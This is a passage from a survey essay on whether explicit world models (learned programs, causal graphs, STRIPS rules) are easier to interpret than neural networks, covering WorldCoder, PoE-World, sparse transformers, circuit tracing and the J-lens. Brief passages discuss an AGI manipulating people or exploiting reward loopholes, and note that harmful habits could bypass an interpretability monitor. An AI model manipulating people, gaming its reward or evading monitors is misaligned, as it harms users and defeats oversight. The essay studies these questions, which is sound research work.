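Here *h* is the share of the records that the program explains. A program that explains 60% of them starts with an estimate of 4/7, about 57%, and one that explains 50% starts at 50%. Each failed repair adds one to the denominator, so a single failure lowers the first program's estimate to 4/8, equal to the second's. WorldCoder chooses which program to repair by sampling randomly around these estimates, which keeps it from spending all its effort on a program that explains many records but is hard to repair.

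The program must match the records and also imply that the agent can reach a reward from where it starts. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never received a reward, the program may include a rule that touching the key brings one. This gives the agent something to try, and the agent corrects the rule if it turns out to be false. The model is harder to interpret as a result, because a line about rewards may be an optimistic guess. An auditor would have to compare the code with the records to tell which lines are supported by evidence.

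Tang and colleagues argue that people can inspect a world model written as a program because programming languages are designed for human readers. They report that their agent needs far less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which takes over a million steps to learn a two-box version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. However, the agent assumes a world without chance or hidden information, and it receives a ready-made list of objects.

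### Many small rules and one learned example

A single program becomes hard to find as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. The following is a simplified version of a rule their system learned for the Atari platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*:

```
if action == "NOOP":                  # the player presses nothing
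    for belt in conveyor_belts:
        if player.touches(belt, side=3, percent=0.6):
            player.velocity_x = -1
```

A reader learns from the rule that a player who stands still on a conveyor belt drifts to the left. The names "player" and "belt" come from the object detector, and the numbers 3 and 0.6 make sense only to someone who has looked up the `touches` function, which the researchers wrote by hand. A reader could take the condition on the action to mean that the belt moves the player only when the player presses nothing, but the researchers' prompt told the language model to tie each effect to an action. Another learned rule describes the arc of a jump without any concept of gravity, by listing the player's vertical speeds as −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6, 9.

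PoE-World turns each rule into a probability distribution that peaks at the predicted value and leaves a little probability for the others. A rule that has no opinion about a quantity spreads its probability evenly. The system then multiplies the distributions, raising each to the power of a learned weight:

P(next state | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ

As an invented example, suppose the possible speeds are −1, 0 and +1. One rule gives 80% to −1 and has weight 2; another gives 80% to 0 and has weight 1; each splits the remaining 20% equally between the other two speeds. Raising each probability to the power of its rule's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.064, 0.008 and 0.001, so the combined model gives −1 a probability of about 88%. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded play as probable as possible and deletes rules whose weight falls below 0.01. Each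 rule is easy to read by itself, but to work out the model's prediction, a reader must find every rule about the same quantity and take the weights into account.

The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, lasting under a minute, and then played for at most 3,000 steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also made harder versions of both games by rearranging familiar objects. The table below includes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't use a world model.

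| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World still loses, though by less than the other agents given little training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a positive score means the agent collected the first key, which takes at least 100 actions. PoE-World was the only agent to collect it, but its planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts on the original game and 4 of 9 on the rearranged one.

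PoE-World's program for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. The short program is easier to read but gets the game wrong, letting the player fly and including bullets that don't exist. The longer program is more accurate, but even it predicted the complete next state correctly in only 31% of randomly chosen test frames, against 10% for WorldCoder's. PoE-World's rules are at least separate from one another and rely on helper functions that people wrote, but this would no longer be true if the machine invented its own subroutines.

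### Good tests can pass bad models

An exact program is valuable for planning. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that looked three steps ahead through a synthesized program scored 7.5, the same as with the real environment. A simple rule of thumb without a world model scored 5.0. When a language model predicted the next states itself, the planner looked only two steps ahead, took 86 seconds instead of 0.03, and scored 0. It may have failed partly because it couldn't parse some of the language model's replies.

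But a program can pass its tests without being exact. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines a common check, which is whether a program predicts the transitions in randomly played games. A program that passes may still not be good enough to play with, because random play may hardly ever reach the positions where a rare rule matters, and a program can omit that rule and still score well. A readable model has an advantage here, because someone who knows the game can notice the missing rule in the code.

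*Mind-Studio* (2026) builds programs for games with hidden information. It replays held-back transitions, returns up to 20 mismatches to the language model and asks for a local patch, at most three times. This can fix errors that the recorded games expose, but even more rounds of repair can't fix errors about situations those games never reached.

### Readable rules with unnamed parts

In the systems above, the program gets words such as "door" and "player" from an outside source. The system in *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) receives no such words, only an image, the number of an action and the image that followed. It learns rules in the style of STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971 in which each action requires certain facts to be true and makes certain facts true or false.

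A neural network first sorts the images into distinct states. A constraint solver then assigns a set of yes-or-no facts to every state and searches for one rule per action that explains the recorded transitions. Finally, a second neural network learns to recognize these facts in new images. One of the rules for stacking blocks reads:

```
pick2
  requires:  b2 true,  b0 false
  effect:    b0 becomes true,  b2 becomes false
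```

Ajith and Chamzas added the name "pick2" for readability; the system identified the action only by a number. Nobody has named the facts b0 and b2, but a reader can still see that the action swaps them and that another rule, "place2", swaps them back. This supports xuan's claim that structure can survive without names.

The evidence is weaker for their simulated dinner table, which has 35 facts and 70 actions. The rule for picking up a banana from one position switches two facts on and eight off. A person would probably mention two changes, that the position is now empty and that the gripper holds a banana. The learned facts evidently divide the scene in some other way, so naming them would take more than filling in labels.

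The rules work well for planning. On real photographs of a table, with 3,000 recorded transitions, every plan reached its goal when the researchers traced it through a hand-built map of the task. In the simulated version, with 12,000 transitions, plans succeeded less often on longer tasks. Rules can also fit the data perfectly and still be useless for planning. The solver normally treats an action never recorded in a given state as probably impossible there. Without this assumption, it still reproduced every recorded transition in both table settings, but it collapsed all the states into two, and no plan succeeded.

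### Chance, pixels and realistic scenes

Both WorldCoder and STRIPS-WM learn deterministic rules, so their models are explicit but not probabilistic, which limits their use outside puzzles. *CASSANDRA* (2026) combines programs with probabilistic learning. It compares this method with WorldCoder in an environment where the reward is profit, but could use WorldCoder only for the parts without randomness. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), an agent learns from a single episode a symbolic model of an open-world game with chance events and many interacting mechanics.

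People still supply most of the vocabulary for these programs. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a language model to write a robot's world model as a probabilistic program, but the prompt includes a code template and an instruction not to define new classes, which Python programs use to create their own kinds of object. PoE-World does not learn from pixels, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair their object detector by hand for each Atari game, so they tested only two. STRIPS-WM does learn from pixels, but when the simulated robot dropped an object between the familiar positions, the network that recognizes facts became unreliable and the system could not recover.

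Work on realistic scenes often divides the task between code and neural networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model maintains the state of a visual world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic images. The related-work survey in *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes a wider shift from grid worlds towards three-dimensional scenes and physical inference. Dividing the task between code and neural networks fits xuan's expectation that programs would suit the composition of objects better than low-level visual patterns. It also means that a person can read only what the code represents.

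### Ruthenis's plan for a standalone world model

An ambitious safety proposal would have the machine find the vocabulary too. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants to produce a powerful world model that is not part of any agent. People could search it for knowledge, such as how to interpret neural networks or align an AGI, without running an AGI. Reading the model would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which Ruthenis considers far easier than deriving the science from scratch. This is a much looser standard of readability than Lipton's simulatability.

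People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, such as a body into organs and cells or an economy into firms and institutions, so that each step fits into working memory. Ruthenis infers from this that the world itself has a layered structure, and argues that a description that follows the layers and states each shared fact only once would be the shortest. A sufficiently powerful compression process, given enough varied data, should therefore find it.

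To make the result readable, the process would measure the world model's length in a language people already know, such as Python. A neural network would add a lot of length because every weight counts. If the process needed an unfamiliar concept, the shortest option would be to define it through a chain of simple steps from known concepts, which a reader could trace back. Ruthenis accepts that searching directly through symbolic structures has worked badly, and requires only the output, not the process, to be symbolic.

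The approach depends largely on whether useful knowledge has short definitions. If recognizing a face takes millions of independent numbers in any language, the shortest description will include them, leaving the reader with unlabelled weights again. Ruthenis acknowledges that people may be able to access parts of their own world models only through intuition. Short code can also be obscure, and the agenda relies on practical adjustments to discourage "code-golfing", or squeezing a program into as few characters as possible. The approach isn't automatically safe either, because the process that builds the model might develop goals.

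Ruthenis optimistically estimates that the work would take three to five years and divides it into three problems. The first is to learn a high-level concept from the low-level variables that make it up, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognize a known concept in different data, as when an eye moves and the same receptor responds to a new object. This problem has no formal statement yet. The third is to divide raw data automatically into sets from which concepts can be learned, and Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for how to do this. Today's systems handle much of the second and third problems with object detectors and hand-written templates.

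## The view that a learned model has no labels, whatever its form

Those detectors and templates also supply the names that make today's programs readable. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes argue that a model learned entirely from raw experience would have no names, and that writing it as a graph or a program wouldn't change this. In their view, an explicit model that could do the same things as a neural network would be hard to read too.

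### Random strings in the sprinkler network

Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from the sprinkler network, whose calculations come out the same when random strings replace its five labels. The same graph could describe a person's sleep: the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects how much the person gets done the next day. Only the labels determine which of the two situations the network is about.

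For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things outside it. In a neural network, this might mean finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees. In a Bayesian network, it means ignoring the labels and working out what each node tracks, and Wentworth sees no reason why this should be easier. A node called "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron, because its name is no evidence that it reliably tracks trees. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, since nobody thinks they understand a neuron because of its name.

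One commenter, Alex Khripin, imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Khripin considered it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth would call it uninterpretable because people who take it for a tree detector are wrong about what it detects. They are talking about different properties, since the detector is structurally interpretable but its name is false. A reader would notice the mismatch in ten lines of code but would mostly have to trust the names in a model with ten million nodes.

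Other commenters replied that labels do carry information. Variables often get their names from the data, as when a column of rainfall readings comes from a rain gauge. This works for measured quantities but not for latent variables. Engineers can also define how a symbol relates to the system's inputs. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs two systems that solve the same problems, and that nobody could hand-code an entire explicit model that matched deep learning. He added that even in large programs written by people, variables stop matching their names, which causes many bugs. But he granted that, for a given size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system. His argument is therefore strongest against learned models and much weaker against small models that people build themselves.

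The dialogue *Why not just train for interpretability* argues that restricting a model's form before training doesn't supply the missing concepts either. When one speaker proposes decision trees, the other replies that researchers tried large collections of them, called random forests, in the 2000s, and that nobody could simply read off what the internal pieces represented. The dialogue compares choosing a model's concepts in advance to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city.

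A researcher who trains networks with sparse connections called this too pessimistic. Just requiring that few features be active at once has produced features closer to the right concepts than single neurons are. Requiring sparse interactions has made some circuits much simpler. Researchers can therefore make progress with rough guesses, though the learned parts may still differ from what people expect. Another commenter trained a network on DNA and hoped to find one neuron for each of two known 22-base-pair motifs. Instead, groups of neurons each responded to a single position within a motif.

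### Counting the unlabelled parts

Byrnes agrees with Wentworth's point but finds the title too strong. He compares how many unlabelled parameters each approach needs for the same task. If a probabilistic program needs 5 and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. But the ratio is the same if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, and then nobody can read either. He would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Today's probabilistic programs typically have a few parameters that people understand, but he expects one scaled up to AGI to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data.

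In a later online debate, Byrnes compared two imaginary image classifiers, one a neural network with 100 million weights and the other 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He says the Python is obviously less inscrutable, but not by much.

Byrnes doubts that a model of the whole world could be small enough to avoid the problem, because the world is full of facts such as "tyres are usually black", which have exceptions of their own (muddy tyres don't look black). In 2025 he considered a model with 175,000 parameters, a millionth of the 175 billion in OpenAI's language model GPT-3. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so this would leave fewer than nine parameters per word. He thinks a causal graph of GPT-3's size would be no easier to understand than the network, since a reader learns nothing from seeing that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with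 weight 0.034. 1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) similarly argues that the inscrutability of today's models has little to do with deep learning.

A theorem that the AI researcher Shane Legg published in 2006 gives this view some further support. It implies that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is complex too. In a discussion of Ruthenis's plan, one participant replied that a complex model can still be well organized. The participant's example was Wikipedia, which nobody can hold in their head but which is structured so that people can find what they need. The theorem doesn't rule out such organization. However, people wrote and titled Wikipedia's articles, and a learned model would need some other source of titles.

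Byrnes makes the same point about scale in answer to xuan's case for learned programs. He accepts that a program for drawing handwritten characters can be structurally interpretable, but says that a model learned the same way and covering everything from the colour of tyres to etiquette to which inequality to try on a maths problem might be a billion times more complicated. xuan suggests that language models could supply the names. Byrnes asks how they would label the intuitions of the physicist Edward Witten thinking about mathematics or of Martin Luther King writing a speech. He also thinks the comparison with neural networks distracts from the more urgent question of whether people could read either kind of model by the time it reached AGI.

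### How long labelling would take

If a person took one minute to work out what a variable stands for and name it, they would label 120,000 variables a year, working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

| Unlabelled variables | Time for one person |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes |
| 5,000 | About two weeks |
| 1 million | 8.3 years |
| 1 billion | 8,300 years |
| 1 trillion | 8.3 million years |

A company could pay people to label a million variables, including all those with nonsense names in Byrnes's Python program. At one minute each, a billion variables would take a thousand people more than eight years. Any variable whose meaning depends on many others would probably take longer than a minute.

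Language models could propose names far faster, but somebody would have to check them. Checking 1% of a billion names would take 83 person-years. That sample would give a good estimate of how many names are wrong but leave nearly all the wrong ones uncorrected. Names also might not be enough. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought the complexity of a billion-node network would overwhelm a reader even if every node came with a few accurate paragraphs of description. The commenter guessed that if we need 1,000 more units of interpretability to use big models safely for critical decisions, converting a neural network into such a labelled network would provide between 1 and 5.

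In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists further obstacles to understanding the world model of a brain-like AGI. Some entries may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if careful study can explain one entry, millions more will remain. The machine also keeps learning as it runs, so overseers would have to pause it repeatedly to study what had changed, and a less careful competitor that never paused would overtake them. Byrnes calls it a "red herring" to ask whether such a world model would be easier to read than a large language model, because developers would face these obstacles either way.

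He has also compared an overseer's task to judging Magnus Carlsen's chess from a dump of the connections in Carlsen's brain. A reader objected that this standard was too high. On Byrnes's own theory, evolved circuits deep in the brain guide Carlsen's learning without understanding chess. Overseers might similarly train part of an AGI to predict a few things that people understand, and leave most of its world model unread. They would have far less to label, but they would depend on those predictions staying accurate in situations unlike those in training.

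### What an explicit form still contributes

One of the first commenters to reply to Wentworth attributed most of the optimism about probabilistic models to how people build them. Engineers can give each piece a function and reason about how the pieces fit together. End-to-end training instead adjusts everything at once to improve the final result, so a piece may not keep the function its designers intended. The commenter expected piecewise design to let people build larger systems before something went catastrophically wrong, though perhaps with much worse performance. Wentworth agreed that a probabilistic model would be more interpretable for the same system, or could handle a more complex system while staying equally interpretable. But he maintained that most of the work in both cases is finding out what the internals correspond to. The commenter accepted that for learned models the difference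 is then one of degree, and wasn't sure it was large.

Another reply is that people who build a system as a Bayesian network know from the start what inference algorithm it runs. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayesian network that nobody had read, this would be a huge advance, because they would know what kind of computation they were studying and could concentrate on the contents. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. His reservation was that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm has basically the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits that restrict which parts interact directly. The reply is therefore a reason to use a known inference algorithm, but knowing the algorithm doesn't make the graph any easier to read.

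In the debate about the image classifiers, Byrnes's opponent argued that discrete code is easier to prove things about, and that a tool could automatically rewrite a program into a simpler equivalent. The opponent's example was modular arithmetic, which we use to add hours on a clock. A neural network may do it with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, but the obvious Python version is far easier to understand. Byrnes replied that the Python version has no unlabelled parameters, which won't be true of an AGI that does anything in the real world. People can recognize tens of thousands of kinds of object, so he doubts that any amount of rewriting would reduce a comparable image classifier to a few hundred lines. He also doubts that proofs would help much with safety, because nobody can describe the real world in a formal proof system.

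Byrnes later accepted a narrower argument from computer security. Programmers who want to prove that software is safe restrict how they write it from the beginning, because proving things about an arbitrary finished program may be impossible. He agreed that it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, and that for some programs of unknown origin nobody can tell in practice. By the same argument, a world model would have to be written in a language that excludes constructions that resist proof. Even short, readable code can resist proof. For example, a simple program can start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. The claim that this program always stops is the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved.

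Byrnes finds it plausible that a probabilistic program could do a task with far fewer parameters than a neural network. Another commenter doubted this, expecting flexible probabilistic models to need roughly as many. The commenter thought they could be much smaller only if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything useful. AXIOM fits the first exception, since it needed far fewer parameters than DreamerV3 in games that suited its built-in assumptions. Whether such a model would still need far fewer parameters in a world that its designers understand less well is an open question.

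### Whether the format matters for alignment

Byrnes goes further and claims that the format of a world model has little to do with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. An aligned AGI would have to distinguish between advising a person and manipulating one, and between an ingenious solution and one that exploits a loophole in its reward. In his view, whether the world model is a graph or a neural network does not explain either distinction. He invites sceptics to assume that the AGI's knowledge is a Bayesian network and see how much closer this brings them to a safe design, and he guesses that the answer is "very little".

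His opponent objected that people who know how a system stores its concepts could write an algorithm to find the smallest set of concepts needed for a given task. An AI restricted to those concepts might be unable to think about manipulating people, even if its world model contained the relevant knowledge. People who know that a system plans by tree search could also limit how far ahead it looks.

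Byrnes replied that manipulation is often useful. The best way to design a better solar cell may include persuading people to fund more experiments, so a search for useful concepts would keep concepts about people. Putting knowledge of people in a separate module wouldn't reliably contain it, because a system that can learn about cars from watching a street can learn about pedestrians in the same way. It's also unclear where to limit the search, because nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans appear, and some may be simpler than the plans people want.

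The objection is more convincing if people can already find the concept of manipulation in the model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that they could then discard the rest of the AGI and train a new decision-making system on the interpreted world model, aimed at the right target from the start. An explicit format would help with this plan only if it made such concepts easier to find, and Byrnes's argument about unlabelled parameters is a reason to doubt that it would at the scale of an AGI.

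## The view that neural networks are no worse a choice

Byrnes expects that a graph large enough for an AGI would be as hard to read as a neural network. If so, developers have little reason to give up neural networks, which are far easier to train. Some researchers defend neural networks on this ground, arguing that anyone who tries to learn a sparse causal graph from raw data will end up with something close to a neural network, and that no equally capable alternative would be much easier to read.

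### From a sparse graph to a neural network

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the argument about training in 2025, in reply to the white paper by Ramstead and colleagues that calls for models built from objects. He accepts much of their picture. A few objects and the laws of motion explain most of the changes in a video's huge number of pixel values, and he thinks this sparse structure may even be what makes the world learnable. But he disagrees with them about whether a machine should learn the sparse graph directly.

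He starts from a factor graph, which writes the probability of a complete state of affairs as a product of functions that each involve only a few variables. The product for the wet pavement is an example whose functions are probability tables. In general, the functions can have any of infinitely many shapes, and nobody knows in advance which variables belong together. An edge in the graph either exists or doesn't, so a computer can't find the right edges by the usual method of making many tiny adjustments.

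Millidge makes the problem manageable through a series of approximations. He replaces each unknown function with a flexible formula, such as a small neural network, whose numbers a computer can tune. The formula has many more numbers than the true function would need.

He then gives every possible arrow a strength that can rise or fall gradually. Ten variables have 90 possible arrows between them, so the computer adjusts 90 strengths instead of searching through more than a trillion graphs. But every variable now has at least a weak link to every other, so the graph is no longer sparse.

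Ideally, the system would also keep a probability distribution over all these numbers and update it as data came in. Exact updating takes too much computation, and Millidge says existing sampling and message-passing methods scale poorly. The most scalable option is to lower the variational free energy (complexity minus accuracy) by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every number a little in the direction that reduces it. The last approximation keeps a single value for each weight instead of a distribution. Accuracy then becomes the log-probability of the data under those values. If the prior favours no values over others, the complexity term no longer affects which values are chosen, and training only has to minimize −log P(data | weights). This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for training language models.

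The result is a set of flexible functions, all linked to one another and trained by gradient descent, which is nearly an ordinary neural network. Removing the weak links would leave zeros scattered among the remaining numbers, but Millidge points out that graphics processors are designed for large, regular blocks of numbers and rarely gain anything from such zeros.

Millidge also thinks a sparse graph would leave out too much. The error of neural networks falls smoothly as they grow and are trained on more data, which suggests that there is always finer detail to learn. To reconcile this with a sparse world, he supposes that a few causes have many connections, while a long tail of others have few. A graph of the main causes would explain most of what happens but miss the tail, where facts like Byrnes's muddy tyres belong.

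The derivation explains well why neural networks are practical to train, but it gives no reason to think they are readable. Each approximation removes something that a reader of the pavement network relied on. Weights replace the tables, and the missing arrow from season to slipperiness, which was informative, becomes one more small number. The system also no longer records how uncertain it is about its parameters. The derivation doesn't prove that every approach ends in a neural network, either. AXIOM adds and merges discrete components, and PoE-World has a language model propose rules, though both have worked only in simple games. Millidge lists advances that could change his verdict: better message-passing or sampling algorithms, chips that benefit from scattered zeros, and discrete optimization methods that can compete with gradient descent. He finds the last somewhat promising because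 of recent success at training networks with very low-precision numbers.

### Whether the subject or the structure is to blame

1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that substantially more readable alternatives probably don't exist, and that talk of them "distracts people with fake options". Part of the evidence is that animals became intelligent by growing more neurons, and that researchers spent decades on specialized programs for vision, speech and translation before fairly simple neural networks overtook them. 1a3orn admits that this doesn't prove that intelligence requires huge numbers of simple connected units, but argues that if it does, today's networks are the most readable version we know of. Anyone with a network's file can look up every weight, whereas neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and in analogue hardware even measuring the strength of a connection could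 be a major task.

1a3orn also argues that neural networks are hard to read because of the subject matter they model. People write about nearly everything, real or imagined. Any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent all of this, so it would be hard to read at first, whatever its form.

In a related discussion in 2025, a programmer argued that opacity was inevitable. He or she reasoned that images and sounds are large sets of numbers, the system has to weigh many pieces of evidence, and the answer is a probability distribution, so the system will look much like a giant matrix. The conclusion does not follow, because RCN also starts from pixels and weighs evidence, yet its nodes have fixed roles. Another participant accepted that opaque systems work better, but argued that people could still agree to use readable ones if those are safer.

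One commenter on 1a3orn's essay agreed that there was no easy alternative but thought the essay understated how badly structured neural networks are. A network appears to store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. It makes the network hard to divide into meaningful parts, whatever subject the network models.

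Another commenter imagined skilled programmers writing ChatGPT by hand in Python, with a chess engine, a rhyme checker and a long list of facts. If someone changed "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" in the list, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada. The program would cover the same subject matter as ChatGPT and be far easier to read. The commenter left open whether any algorithm could write it.

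### Two networks with the same error

If networks were hard to read only because of their subject matter, two models that predicted the same data equally well should be about equally hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

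They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every unit outside the circuit frozen at its average value. A circuit is a set of units, such as neurons, and the connections between them. The sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks with similar error on the training data. Structure therefore matters a great deal, at least in small networks on easy tasks, and the claim that the difficulty comes from the domain is only partly right.

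The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The network can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, but it does badly when only the circuit is removed.

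A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. From this, one can predict that a very long list will dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete network, and very long lists caused the same mistake in dense networks of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the network would behave on new inputs.

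Gao and colleagues left most of the network uninterpreted. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

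Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to grow them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way. The extra computation is consistent with Millidge's warning about scattered zeros, although the training method was also inefficient and left many neurons unused.

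In an online discussion of the work, one of its researchers called the 100-to-1,000 figure pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. The researcher thought a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or about one generation of GPT, would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. Another participant thought that light pressure towards sparsity leaves a network almost as messy as before, while strong pressure severely limits what it can do. The solution would be to discover structure that the world really has and build it into the network, which might make the network both more readable and more capable. RCN's separation of contours from surfaces had that effect on a small scale.

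Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse network alongside "bridges", simple functions that translate the activity of one network into that of the other. They changed the sparse network's unit for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense network. The dense network then became much more likely to write a single mark where it would have written a double one. A second example worked less well, and they describe these results as preliminary.

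### Tracing one answer in an ordinary network

Because developers use dense networks, most research in mechanistic interpretability tries to recover readable features and algorithms from them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

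Features alone don't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a partial copy of an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. The copy replaces some of the model's components with a "transcoder" trained to imitate them using more interpretable features. They then draw an attribution graph showing how the features affected one another and the output on a particular prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* makes such graphs for other models. It calculates the direct effect of every active feature on every other, with separate "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Users can check an explanation by changing a feature's value and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies.

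An attribution graph resembles a small causal graph with labelled nodes, but it covers only one prompt. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend to one word rather than another. The connections between features are too noisy to read across prompts, so researchers need a new graph for each one. Because the transcoder is a separate network, a graph may partly reflect how the transcoder works. According to Neuronpedia, researchers at several other organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method.

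Such a graph may be very useful to an auditor who wants to know why a model gave one answer, but finding out what the model has learned about the world would require a way to combine thousands of these graphs.

### Words inside a language model

Wentworth and Byrnes mainly object that the parts of learned models have no names. Language models have one advantage here because they already have a vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use that vocabulary to name some of what happens inside Anthropic's Claude models.

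Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the words the model produces then or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J* per layer. Leaving out a normalization step, the lens computes

word scores = W × J × h

where *h* is the activity to interpret and *W* is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final layer into words. The highest-scoring words describe what the activity would, on average, dispose the model to say.

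For example, the researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens returned "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens returned 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

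These components never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on its answers. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the representation into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%.

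But much of the model's processing doesn't depend on anything the lens reads. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must therefore also have represented the language in a form the swap didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could bypass the lens in the same way if training had reinforced it enough, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

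The lens has other limitations. It can only show concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It returns mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), he says the lens mainly finds a model's variables rather than the algorithm that computes them. It therefore provides some naming interpretability but little structural interpretability, the reverse of STRIPS-WM, whose rules are clear but whose facts have no names. Nanda expects the lens to miss important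 things and produce many false positives, so he would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. He also calls sparse autoencoders useful but "somewhat limited and flawed", citing negative results on practical tasks.

The names also come from an outside source, as they do in PoE-World, because Claude learned its vocabulary from human text. A network trained only on video without text would have no such vocabulary for a lens to use. The J-lens therefore works better as a solution to the labelling problem for language models than for the kind of world model Byrnes has in mind, which learns from raw experience.

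### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether explicit models are easier to read, researchers would have to train an explicit model and a neural network to perform equally well on the same task, then give the same readers the same test on both. For example, people who had built neither system could try to predict how each one behaves on new inputs or find a fault planted in it. The experiment comparing AXIOM with DreamerV3 used the same games for both, but it measured scores and size and didn't test readers. Gao and colleagues compared models with matched error, but both were neural networks, and they measured circuit size, which is only a rough substitute for a reader's understanding.

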